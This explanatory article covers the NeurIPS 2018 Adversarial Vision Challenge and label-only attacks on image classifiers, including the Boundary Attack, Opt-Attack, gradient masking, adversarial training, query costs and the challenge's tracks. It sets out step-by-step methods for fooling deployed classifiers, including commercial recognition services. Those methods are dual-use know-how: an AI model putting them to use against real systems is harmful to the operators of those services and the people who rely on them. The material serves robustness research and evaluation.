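# The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge and decision-based attacks

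## What an attacker can see, and why robustness was hard to measure by 2017

The Adversarial Vision Challenge, part of the 2018 machine-learning conference NeurIPS (then abbreviated NIPS), was a competition between image classifiers and programs designed to fool them. An attacking program could not look inside a classifier. It could submit up to 1,000 altered versions of each original image, and it received only the label that the classifier chose for each one. Researchers call an attack that uses only these labels a decision-based attack (also label-only or hard-label). In their proposal for the competition, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons for wanting more decision-based attacks. Deployed systems such as self-driving cars do not reveal their inner workings, and attacks that need more information were easy to block with tricks that left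 the classifier as fragile as before.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. The challenge used color images of 64 by 64 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes this list through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and its last layer produces one score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two classes, scores of 3 for "airplane" and 1 for "cat" become 88% and 12%. The label is the class with the highest probability, but it doesn't include the probability itself, so a classifier that is 51% sure of an airplane returns the same label as one that is 99.9% sure.

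An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), Google's classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph of a panda a "gibbon" after changes about as small as an 8-bit image file can record. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

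The field mostly uses two measures to define "slightly". The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes only two values of an image, by 0.03 and 0.04, the L2 distance is 0.05 and the L∞ distance is 0.04. Shifting all 12,288 values of a challenge image by 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file, gives an L2 distance of 0.43 but an L∞ distance of only 0.004. Changing a single value by 0.43 gives the same L2 distance, but an L∞ distance more than a hundred times larger.

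Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$. For 12,288 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and steps of 1/255, the rise is 4.8, enough to overturn the lead of 3 to 1 above. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.04, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. The attacker therefore needs the right direction, and how hard that is to find depends on what the attacker can see.

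### Four kinds of access

An attacker with full access to the model, called white-box access, can use the gradient to find the direction with little computation. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input value, showing how fast the model's error (its "loss") rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the signs of those slopes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted distance if it has moved too far.

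Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they need and listed the defenses that seemed to stop the established kinds. A defender could counter gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, for instance by inserting an operation that has no slope.

Score-based attacks use the model's output probabilities but not its internals. The attacker makes small changes to the input and estimates the gradient from how the probability changes. Estimating one gradient for a 64-by-64 color image by moving each value up and then down would take 24,576 queries, so practical methods change many values at once in random directions. Defenders countered these attacks with noise, for example by switching off random units each time the model runs, which hides the tiny differences the attacker is trying to measure.

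A transfer attack works without querying the target model. The attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data and uses its gradients to build adversarial examples against it. The attack relies on models trained for the same task often making the same mistakes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced a defense that adds perturbations made on several other models to the training data. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 defense competition.

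Hardly anyone had built a defense against attackers who see only labels, because so few such attacks existed. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) came closest to a working one. It used the target's labels to train a surrogate model, choosing new query images in the directions where the surrogate's output varied most. After 800 queries, a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96% of the resulting adversarial examples, and one hosted by Google misclassified 89%. But handwritten digits are easy for a surrogate to learn, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge pointed out that nobody had shown the method working on varied natural photographs. Their Boundary Attack, published in December 2017, did not use a surrogate.

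### Hiding the gradient

A one-pixel image is enough to show a flaw that several of these defenses share. Let the input be a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and take two classifiers that both label it "airplane" below 0.6 and "cat" above. In the first, the probability of "cat" rises smoothly as $1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.6)})$. At $x = 0.5$ the probability is 27% and the slope is about 2, so the attacker can tell that increasing $x$ makes "cat" more likely, and an increase of just over 0.1 changes the label. In the second, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The slope at 0.5 is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though the same increase would change the label.

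The second classifier is no more robust, because its nearest adversarial example is still just past 0.6. An attacker can compute 0.61 on the first classifier and submit it to the second. An attacker who sees only labels can try 1.0 ("cat"), then 0.75 ("cat"), then 0.625 ("cat"), then 0.5625 ("airplane"), and keep halving the interval to locate the threshold. Papernot and colleagues named this flaw gradient masking. The model has no useful gradients, but its decision boundary, the surface where its label changes, has barely moved. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, observed that the crudest form of gradient masking is to return the label and withhold the probabilities. This gives the attacker less information, but every image that fooled the model still fools it.

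Defensive distillation is the standard example from real networks. It trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first, and during training both networks divide their scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. At test time, $T$ is set back to 1. Suppose $T$ was 100 and two scores are 200 apart. During training, dividing by $T$ reduced the gap to 2, and the softmax gave probabilities of 88% and 12%. At test time the gap is the full 200, and the smaller probability, around $e^{-200}$, is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero and the slope becomes zero too. According to Brendel and colleagues, the success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, then returned to nearly 100% once attackers used gradients of the raw scores instead.

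Gradient masking can take forms other than zero gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also lists gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on randomness at test time, and gradients too large to use. Masking can arise even if the defender doesn't intend it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes it as a solution that learning algorithms find fairly easily when training rewards resistance to attack without specifying how to achieve it.

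### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training is the obvious response to adversarial examples: make them during training, and train the model to label them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

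Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for a perturbation and $L$ for the loss. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss for the current weights. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under those perturbations. In practice, for each batch of training images, the program runs an attack and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

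Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training has to approximate it with an attack. If that attack is weak, the loss on attacked images can fall because the particular attack works badly on the network, even if the network hasn't become robust. Tramèr and colleagues found this in an Inception v3 network trained against single-step attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network misclassified 26.6% of test images perturbed using its own gradient, but 36.3% when the perturbations used the gradient of a different, undefended network. An attacker who knows less about the network should not do more damage unless the network's own gradient is misleading.

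Their ensemble method avoids this problem by taking some of the perturbations from fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks. Mądry and colleagues still attacked the model itself but made the attack stronger by using PGD with several steps from a random starting point, which takes far more computation.

### Every attack gives an upper bound

Let $d^*$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on a given image. A successful attack finds a misclassified image at some distance $d$, which proves only that $d^*$ is at most $d$, since a better attack might find a closer one. An attack can therefore prove that a model is fragile but not that it is robust, and a weaker attack makes the model look more robust. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a fixed perturbation size, is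 likewise an upper bound on the true figure. A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The attacks below could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

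| Attack on the same network | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| PGD, transferred from an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |
| PGD, transferred from a separately trained copy with the same defense | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method, full access | 56.1% |
| PGD with 20 steps, full access | 45.8% |

Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Even the 45.8% figure is only the best bound those attacks could give.

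*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack causes. For some published defenses, obscurity accounted for essentially all of the apparent robustness. A denoising network, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet in its original evaluation but 0% under the paper's stronger attacks. A defense that relies on randomness fell from 36% to under 1%. In both cases, the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

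Nobody could say how close good attacks came to $d^*$ on networks of realistic size, but Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, computed it for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a program to search exhaustively by logic. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient method that looks for the smallest perturbation, came within about 12% of the true L∞ minimum on average, though in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation the attack found. The researchers also trained a second copy of the network by Mądry's method, and its true minimum was 4.2 times larger. That is good evidence that this form of adversarial training does more than hide gradients, at least in a very small network. Doubts about standard attacks persisted for larger networks. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019),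 in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found robust accuracies similar to, and sometimes well below, those measured with PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

In principle, white-box testing is enough to measure robustness, since an attacker with full access can do everything that a label-only attacker can. In practice, masking can make an attack that uses gradients do worse than one that doesn't. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), whose writers include four of the challenge's organizers, treats this result as strong evidence of masking. But checking for it was slow. As late as 2019, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) described the choice as one between gradient attacks that were fast but brittle and score- and decision-based attacks that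 were fairly reliable but slow.

### Two forerunners

The organizers of the 2018 challenge named two related competitions, and some of them had helped run both. In one, the NIPS 2017 competition, attacks could not query the models and had to produce images that fooled as many unknown classifiers as possible, within L∞ limits of 4/255 to 16/255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the winning defense, which used denoising, classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly on average but only 11.8% against its most damaging attack. Uesato and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the same approach to 0%. Brendel and colleagues concluded that generic attacks like those in the 2017 competition are much easier to withstand than attacks made for a particular model.

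The Robust Vision Benchmark, which three of the Tübingen organizers started in August 2017, by contrast ran continuously and let attacks use both the confidence scores and the gradients of submitted models. The organizers considered this access useful for measuring robustness but unrealistic as a security test, because few real systems would expose either.

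## The Boundary Attack and the first label-only methods, December 2017 to mid-2018

Most attacks start from the original image and push it toward a wrong label. An attacker who sees only labels gets almost no guidance from this, because nearly every small change leaves the label the same. Moving in a random direction until the label changes does work, but Brendel and colleagues noted that the resulting perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient attacks. Their Boundary Attack of December 2017 instead starts from an input that the model already labels wrongly, which need not resemble the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

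### One step of the attack

An untargeted attack starts from noise, with a random value for every pixel. If the model gives the noise the same label as the original image, the attacker draws again. A targeted attack can start from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

Let $o$ be the original, $\tilde o^{k-1}$ the attacker's current image after $k-1$ steps, $d$ the L2 distance and $\eta^k$ the next change to try. The change should be random, apart from three conditions:

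$$\tilde o^{k-1}_i + \eta^k_i \in [0,1] \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

$$\lVert \eta^k \rVert_2 = \delta \cdot d(o, \tilde o^{k-1})$$

$$d(o, \tilde o^{k-1}) - d(o, \tilde o^{k-1} + \eta^k) = \epsilon \cdot d(o, \tilde o^{k-1})$$

The first condition keeps the result a valid image. The second sets the length of the change to a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance, so steps get shorter as that distance shrinks. The third requires the change to reduce the distance by a fraction $\epsilon$.

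Drawing a random change that meets all three conditions exactly is difficult, so Brendel and colleagues approximate it:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for each pixel value, and scale the whole list to the length $\delta \cdot d$.
2. Add it to the current image, then pull the result back onto the sphere of images that are exactly as far from the original as before. This is the sideways step.
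3. Query the model. If the label is correct again, discard the step and start over.
4. If the label is still wrong, move straight toward the original by the fraction $\epsilon$ and query again. Keep the new image only if its label is wrong too.

The current image is therefore always misclassified and never moves farther from the original, so the attacker can stop at any time and have an adversarial example. The attack uses the model's output only for a yes-or-no test, so "wrong label" can be replaced by any other test, as long as the attacker can start from an input that passes it. The test could be whether the correct class is missing from the top five, or whether a speech recognizer gets enough words wrong.

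### Three steps on a two-pixel image

In a simple example, an image has two pixels with values (0.3, 0.2), and the model gives the wrong label whenever the second pixel exceeds 0.45. The nearest adversarial example lies just past (0.3, 0.45), at a distance of 0.25, but the attacker does not know this. The attack starts from (0.7, 0.5), which the model mislabels and which is 0.5 away from the original image. In this example, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, much larger than in practice. With two pixels, the sphere is a circle, so a sideways step can go only clockwise or counterclockwise.

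| Step | After the sideways step | After the step toward the original | Outcome | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, counterclockwise | (0.633, 0.573), wrong label | (0.600, 0.535), wrong label | keep | 0.450 |
| 2, clockwise | (0.660, 0.470), wrong label | (0.624, 0.443), correct label | discard | 0.450 |
| 3, counterclockwise | (0.528, 0.588), wrong label | (0.506, 0.549), wrong label | keep | 0.405 |

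Six queries have reduced the distance by 19%. The counterclockwise steps helped because they raised the second pixel, which left room to move toward the original without crossing the boundary. In step 2 the sideways move used up that room.

Progress is much slower on real images. On the two-pixel image, half of the possible sideways steps go in exactly the right direction. An image in the 2018 challenge had 12,288 values, and a random step in that many dimensions typically has only about 0.9% of its length along any particular useful direction, so most of each sideways step is wasted.

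### Adjusting the step sizes

Fixed step sizes would also stop working near the end. Suppose the two-pixel attack has reached (0.3, 0.452), almost the best point. The current image is at the top of the circle, so a sideways step in either direction lowers the second pixel. With $\delta$ still at 0.2, the second pixel would fall to 0.447, and the model would give the correct label.

The attack therefore adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the sideways steps are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of them should keep the wrong label. The attack reduces $\delta$ when the share is much lower and increases $\delta$ when the share is near half or above. It reduces $\epsilon$, the size of the step toward the original, if too few complete steps succeed (for example, fewer than 25%), and increases $\epsilon$ if many do. The search has converged when $\epsilon$ approaches zero.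 Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region methods, which use a simple approximation of a function only within a small region and shrink that region when the approximation fails.

The reference code is part of Foolbox, a software library of attacks from the same research group. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, both step sizes start at 0.01, and each adjustment multiplies or divides them by 1.5. The code tries up to 25 random directions per iteration. It also blends noise into the original image until the label changes, which gives a starting point closer to the original than pure noise.

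Measuring success rates takes many queries. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) introduced a faster variant, the biased Boundary Attack, in *Guessing Smart*. They found that with fewer than 15,000 queries, the measured rates were so noisy that using them to adjust the step sizes did more harm than good. They replaced the scheme with a simpler one that shrinks both steps after each failure and restores them after a success.

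### How close it came to gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with three gradient-based attacks: the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. Carlini–Wagner runs a long optimization that balances keeping the perturbation small against making the classifier give a wrong label.

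The tests used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 250 images from ImageNet. For each image, the researchers divided the squared L2 distance by the number of pixel values. The table gives the median of this figure in millionths. Smaller numbers mean a stronger attack. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are standard ImageNet classifiers.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
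|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |

Multiplying an entry by the number of values in the image and taking the square root gives the ordinary L2 distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the Boundary Attack's median is $\sqrt{0.0000056 \times 3072} \approx 0.13$. That distance corresponds to changing one pixel value by 13% of its range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.6 of a brightness level.

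The Boundary Attack was the best of the four on CIFAR-10 and second-best everywhere else. Its median distance was at most 28% larger than that of the best gradient attack. In targeted attacks, it did worse than Carlini–Wagner on all three networks tested, with a median distance 32% larger on VGG-19 and 5% larger on CIFAR-10.

This is a remarkable result for an attack that sees only labels, although the comparison may have favored it. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) objected in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that Brendel and colleagues had run Carlini–Wagner with a single value of the parameter that balances its two goals, and that searching for the best value on each image would have found smaller perturbations. In their test with that search, on 100 CIFAR-10 images, Carlini–Wagner reached an average distance of 0.10. The Boundary Attack reached 0.15 after about 220,000 queries,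 which is still small but 50% larger.

The Boundary Attack can also get stuck in a local minimum. When Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on one image, five runs ended at one perturbation and five at another that was about 1.5 times larger in L2 distance. A single run can therefore overstate a model's robustness, even after the run has converged.

### What the missing information costs

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image. Each forward pass runs the network once, so it counts as one query for a label-only attacker. DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, which compute gradients. Carlini–Wagner needed about 16,000 of each.

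Those figures are for attacks that run until they can barely improve. Most of the visible progress comes much earlier. For one photograph in the paper, the typical change to a pixel value after 1,053 queries was about 23 brightness levels out of 255, which looks like heavy static. It fell to under 3 levels after 4,513 queries and about a quarter of a level after 200,667. In a targeted run, the attack started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it toward one of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the model still returned "Dalmatian".

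An attacker who wants a change that people won't notice can therefore stop long before the millionth query. Someone measuring a model's robustness has to keep going, because stopping early makes the model look more robust than it is. After a thousand queries, the noise from the plain version of the attack was still visible.

### Masked gradients and hidden models

Label-only attacks were promising mainly because gradient masking was not expected to stop them, and Brendel and colleagues could test this on defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that this defense shrank the gradients attackers use by a factor of $10^{30}$.

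Breaking defensive distillation with gradients had required working out why existing attacks failed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the raw scores that a digit classifier feeds into its softmax. The sum of the scores' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at a temperature of 100. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100, as in training, before computing gradients, and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images, up from 0.45%.

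The Boundary Attack worked on distilled networks without modification. Brendel and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, giving it only the labels. FGSM failed on both distilled networks. The Boundary Attack's median distance was only 8% higher than on the undistilled network for MNIST, and rose from 0.13 to 0.20 for CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the rise of about half might mean that the distilled network was slightly more robust or that the attack worked slightly less well on it. But even 0.20 is a tiny distance, far from the near-immunity that the failed gradient attacks had suggested.

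Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial image-recognition services from Clarifai, one that recognized more than 500 brands and another that recognized more than 10,000 celebrities. They had no access to the models or their training data. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They cropped photographs to 100 by 100 pixels, checked that the service recognized each one, and counted the attack as successful if the service then returned a different name or none.

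The attack stopped the brand service from reporting the Shell and SAP logos with perturbations about as small as those on ImageNet. Most of the other images needed much larger perturbations, with a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01, or typically 8 to 25 brightness levels per pixel value. Some of the results had slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues published five examples for each service but no success rate, so the experiment shows that label-only attacks on hidden commercial models were possible, but not how reliable they were.

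### Estimating a gradient from labels

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tried to recover a gradient from the labels, whereas the Boundary Attack takes random steps and checks them. Their targeted attack adds noise to copies of an image and uses the share that get the target label as a smooth stand-in for the target class's probability. This share is close to one when the image lies deep inside the target class's region and falls as the image gets closer to the boundary.

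The method is general enough to use a ranked list of labels if a service returns one. For a list of the top $k$ labels, each image $x$ gets a score $R(x) = k - \text{rank}$, where the rank is the target label's place in the list. With $k = 5$, first place scores 4 and fifth place scores 0. With $k = 1$, the case in the challenge, the score reveals only whether the model returned the target label. The attack then averages this score over noisy copies:

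$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\,u \sim \text{Uniform}[-\mu,\mu]}\big[R(x+u)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R(x + u_j)$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest change the noise may make to a pixel value, and $n$ is the number of noisy copies. Ilyas and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.001 and $n$ to 50.

To estimate the slope, the attack measures $S$ a small distance forward and backward along a random direction. If 30 of 50 noisy copies get the target label on the forward side and only 20 do on the backward side, the forward direction probably leads deeper into the target class. The attack estimates the whole gradient by adding up many random directions, each weighted by the difference in $S$ along it.

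If the image is too far from the boundary, all 50 copies get the same label and the estimate is zero. The attack therefore starts from an image of the target class and stays near the boundary. It alternates between two steps. The first moves the image closer to the original by shrinking the largest change allowed to any pixel value as far as possible while keeping the target label. The second uses the estimated gradient to move deeper into the target class, which allows the limit to shrink further. Ilyas and colleagues noted that their attack resembles the Boundary Attack, which they described as concurrent work.

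Averaging over 50 noisy copies of each of 50 points takes 2,500 queries per gradient estimate, more than twice the challenge's total query limit for an image. Ilyas and colleagues tested their attacks on an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, with a random target class for each image and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
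| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker could not see the top label's probability, the attack needed about 54 times as many queries, but its success rate fell by less than four percentage points. The label-only result comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000, but the difference in queries is far too large for the smaller sample to explain. Withholding probabilities slowed the attack but did little to protect the model from an attacker with enough time and money.

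### Searching over directions

In July 2018, Cheng and colleagues took a different approach with Opt-Attack. The label is a poor guide for optimization because it is a step function, flat almost everywhere and then suddenly different. The distance to the boundary is not. Their attack therefore searches over directions and asks how far away the boundary is in each one. For an original image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, a model $f$ and a direction $\theta$, they define

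$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\Big) \neq y_0\Big\}$$

A targeted attack replaces the condition with $f(\cdot) = t$ for the target label $t$. The direction with the smallest $g$ leads to the closest adversarial example, so the attack minimizes $g(\theta)$.

On the two-pixel image, the direction from the original to the first starting point is (0.8, 0.6). The boundary is 0.25 higher than the original, so the distance to it along this direction, $g$, is 0.25 / 0.6 ≈ 0.417. The distance is 0.354 at 45 degrees and reaches its minimum, 0.25, straight up. A small change in direction changes $g$ only a little, even though the model's output is only "right" or "wrong".

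Measuring $g$ takes several queries. For the first direction, the attack moves away from the original in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval to pin down the boundary. For later directions it starts from the previous distance, moves outward or inward by 1% at a time until it has the boundary between two points, and halves that interval. A random vector $u$ then gives an estimate of the gradient of $g$:

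$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u$$

Cheng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005. In the two-pixel example, taking $u$ = (−0.6, 0.8) turns the direction upward. The boundary distance falls from 0.4167 to 0.4139, so the slope along $u$ is about −0.55. The attack then moves $\theta$ against the slope with the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \hat g$, where $\eta$ is now the step size. With $\eta = 0.2$, the new direction is about (0.73, 0.69) and the boundary distance is 0.37.

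The two distances in this example differ by less than 0.003, so the attack has to locate the boundary very precisely or the error will dominate the slope estimate. Narrowing an interval from 1% of the distance to 0.00001 takes nine halvings. Cheng and colleagues found a single random vector too noisy for real images and averaged the estimates from 20, which at that precision would take around 200 queries per gradient. They used more queries to test step sizes.

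In return, the method came with a convergence guarantee that the Boundary Attack lacked. If $g$ is smooth, the number of iterations needed to bring the average squared slope below $\delta^2$ grows at most in proportion to $n/\delta^2$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $\delta$ is now the desired precision. Larger images may therefore need more iterations. The theorem doesn't guarantee finding the closest adversarial example, because a direction with almost no slope may be only a local minimum.

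Cheng and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 images per data set, running the Boundary Attack with Foolbox's default settings. The distances below are averages.

| Test | Boundary Attack | Opt-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.11 after 143,357 queries | 1.05 after 51,683 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.150 after 220,144 | 0.145 after 133,662 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 3.77 after 260,797 | 3.11 after 237,342 |
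| MNIST, targeted | 1.87 after 192,018 | 1.85 after 46,248 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.221 after 140,572 | 0.237 after 141,437 |

The paper's summary claim of three to four times fewer queries matches the results on digit images. The reduction was closer to 40% for untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, and Opt-Attack was slightly worse on targeted ones.

Because computing $g$ requires only labels, the attack also works on models that have no gradients. Cheng and colleagues tried it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify by adding up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no rules. After about 32,000 queries, the attack fooled a tree model that recognized 98.1% of MNIST digits with an average perturbation of 0.55, roughly half the distance needed to fool the neural network.

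### Too many queries

All three methods could find small perturbations, but they were expensive to run. Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries to one classifier after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack on a single image would cost about $2,400. The median run of their own label-only attack would cost around $6,500 at that rate. A service could also detect the attack, because the customer would be submitting a million noisy versions of the same picture.

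Brunner and colleagues later ran all three attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with the same target classes and a limit of 15,000 queries. An attack succeeded if it brought the L2 distance below 25.89, equivalent to changing every value by 0.05.

| Attack | Success after 1,000 queries | After 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 33% |
| Opt-Attack | 4% | 7% |
| Label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

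No run of the attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded before 276,000 queries, and its median of 2.48 million was close to the original figure. The comparisons by Cheng and colleagues and by Brunner and colleagues barely overlap, so their different rankings of the other two attacks may not conflict. The ImageNet results of Cheng and colleagues start at 71,100 queries and cover only untargeted attacks, while Brunner and colleagues tested targeted attacks and stopped at 15,000. Brunner and colleagues also chose their own step sizes for the Boundary Attack and started it from the most similar image of the target class. They thought these choices might explain why it did better than in earlier tests. Opt-Attack may need many queries before its more careful measurements give it an advantage.

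Later researchers kept the idea of searching over directions but tried to reduce the number of queries it needed. *Sign-OPT*, which builds on Opt-Attack, describes the earlier label-only methods as typically needing more than 20,000 queries per image. Work on speeding up the search continued in 2025 with *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*.

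A limit of 1,000 queries gives an attacker little information. In an untargeted attack, the attacker learns from each query only whether the label is still correct, which is at most one bit. A challenge image has 12,288 values, so 1,000 queries are too few to determine, for an arbitrary gradient, even whether each value should go up or down. To work within the limit, an attacker needs some idea of the right direction before the first query.

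## How the 2018 challenge was run and scored

The Adversarial Vision Challenge was one of eight competitions that NIPS (2018) accepted from 21 proposals. Several of its organizers had worked on the attacks and contests described above. Wieland Brendel, the lead coordinator, and Jonas Rauber had developed the Boundary Attack in Matthias Bethge's laboratory at the University of Tübingen, where the software engineer Behar Veliqi also worked. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University had trained surrogate models on a target's labels. Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain had led the 2017 competition. Marcel Salathé and Sharada Mohanty of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, had co-founded crowdAI, which hosted the challenge.

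The organizers wanted measurable progress toward models that are harder to fool and attacks that work against a wider range of models. In their proposal, Brendel and colleagues compared defenses to ciphers, which earn trust only by surviving attempts to break them. They therefore set up a game in which attackers could adapt to the latest models and defenders to the latest attacks. They expected that real robustness would require networks to learn very different image features.

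### Tracks, images and baselines

The challenge had three tracks. In the untargeted attack track, a program received an image and access to a model, and had to find the most similar image that the model labeled wrongly. In the targeted attack track, the program also received a target class and had to make the model return that label. In the robust model track, entrants submitted classifiers and tried to make the smallest successful perturbation as large as possible. As examples of the risks, Brendel and colleagues described a system that misses a stop sign (untargeted) and one that reads a $10 check as a $1,000,000 check (targeted).

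Unlike the 2017 competition, the 2018 challenge set no maximum perturbation. It ranked attacks by how small their perturbations were, so attackers gained by shrinking a perturbation that already worked. TJUMM, whose team came fourth in both attack tracks, noted that this scoring differed from earlier contests.

All three tracks used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 color photographs in 200 classes, each 64 by 64 pixels. In their 2020 final report, Brendel and colleagues explained that the full ImageNet would have required too much computing power from entrants, and that CIFAR-10 images are so small that even people often struggle to recognize them.

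The organizers collected new photographs for testing. They released 500 for development and kept another 600 secret until the end, far fewer than the 4,500 planned in their proposal. However, the figures in the final report are inconsistent, because Brendel and colleagues also describe two development rounds with 200 different secret images each and a final round with 500 unused ones, which would require 900 secret images rather than 600.

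Entrants did not have to start from nothing. The organizers supplied code for these baselines, along with trained weights for the models:

- **Models:** an ordinary ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 18 layers; a ResNet-18 with fixed noise built in; and a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the network's scores for an image and for an attacked copy, and which later proved weaker than it had seemed.
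- **Untargeted attacks:** random noise drawn from a bell curve; "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white; a shortened Boundary Attack; and two transfer attacks, one with a single gradient step and one with many, both using the ResNet-50 baseline as the surrogate.
- **Targeted attacks:** blending an image of the target class into the original until the label changes; the Pointwise Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves its values back toward the original one at a time; and the Boundary Attack.

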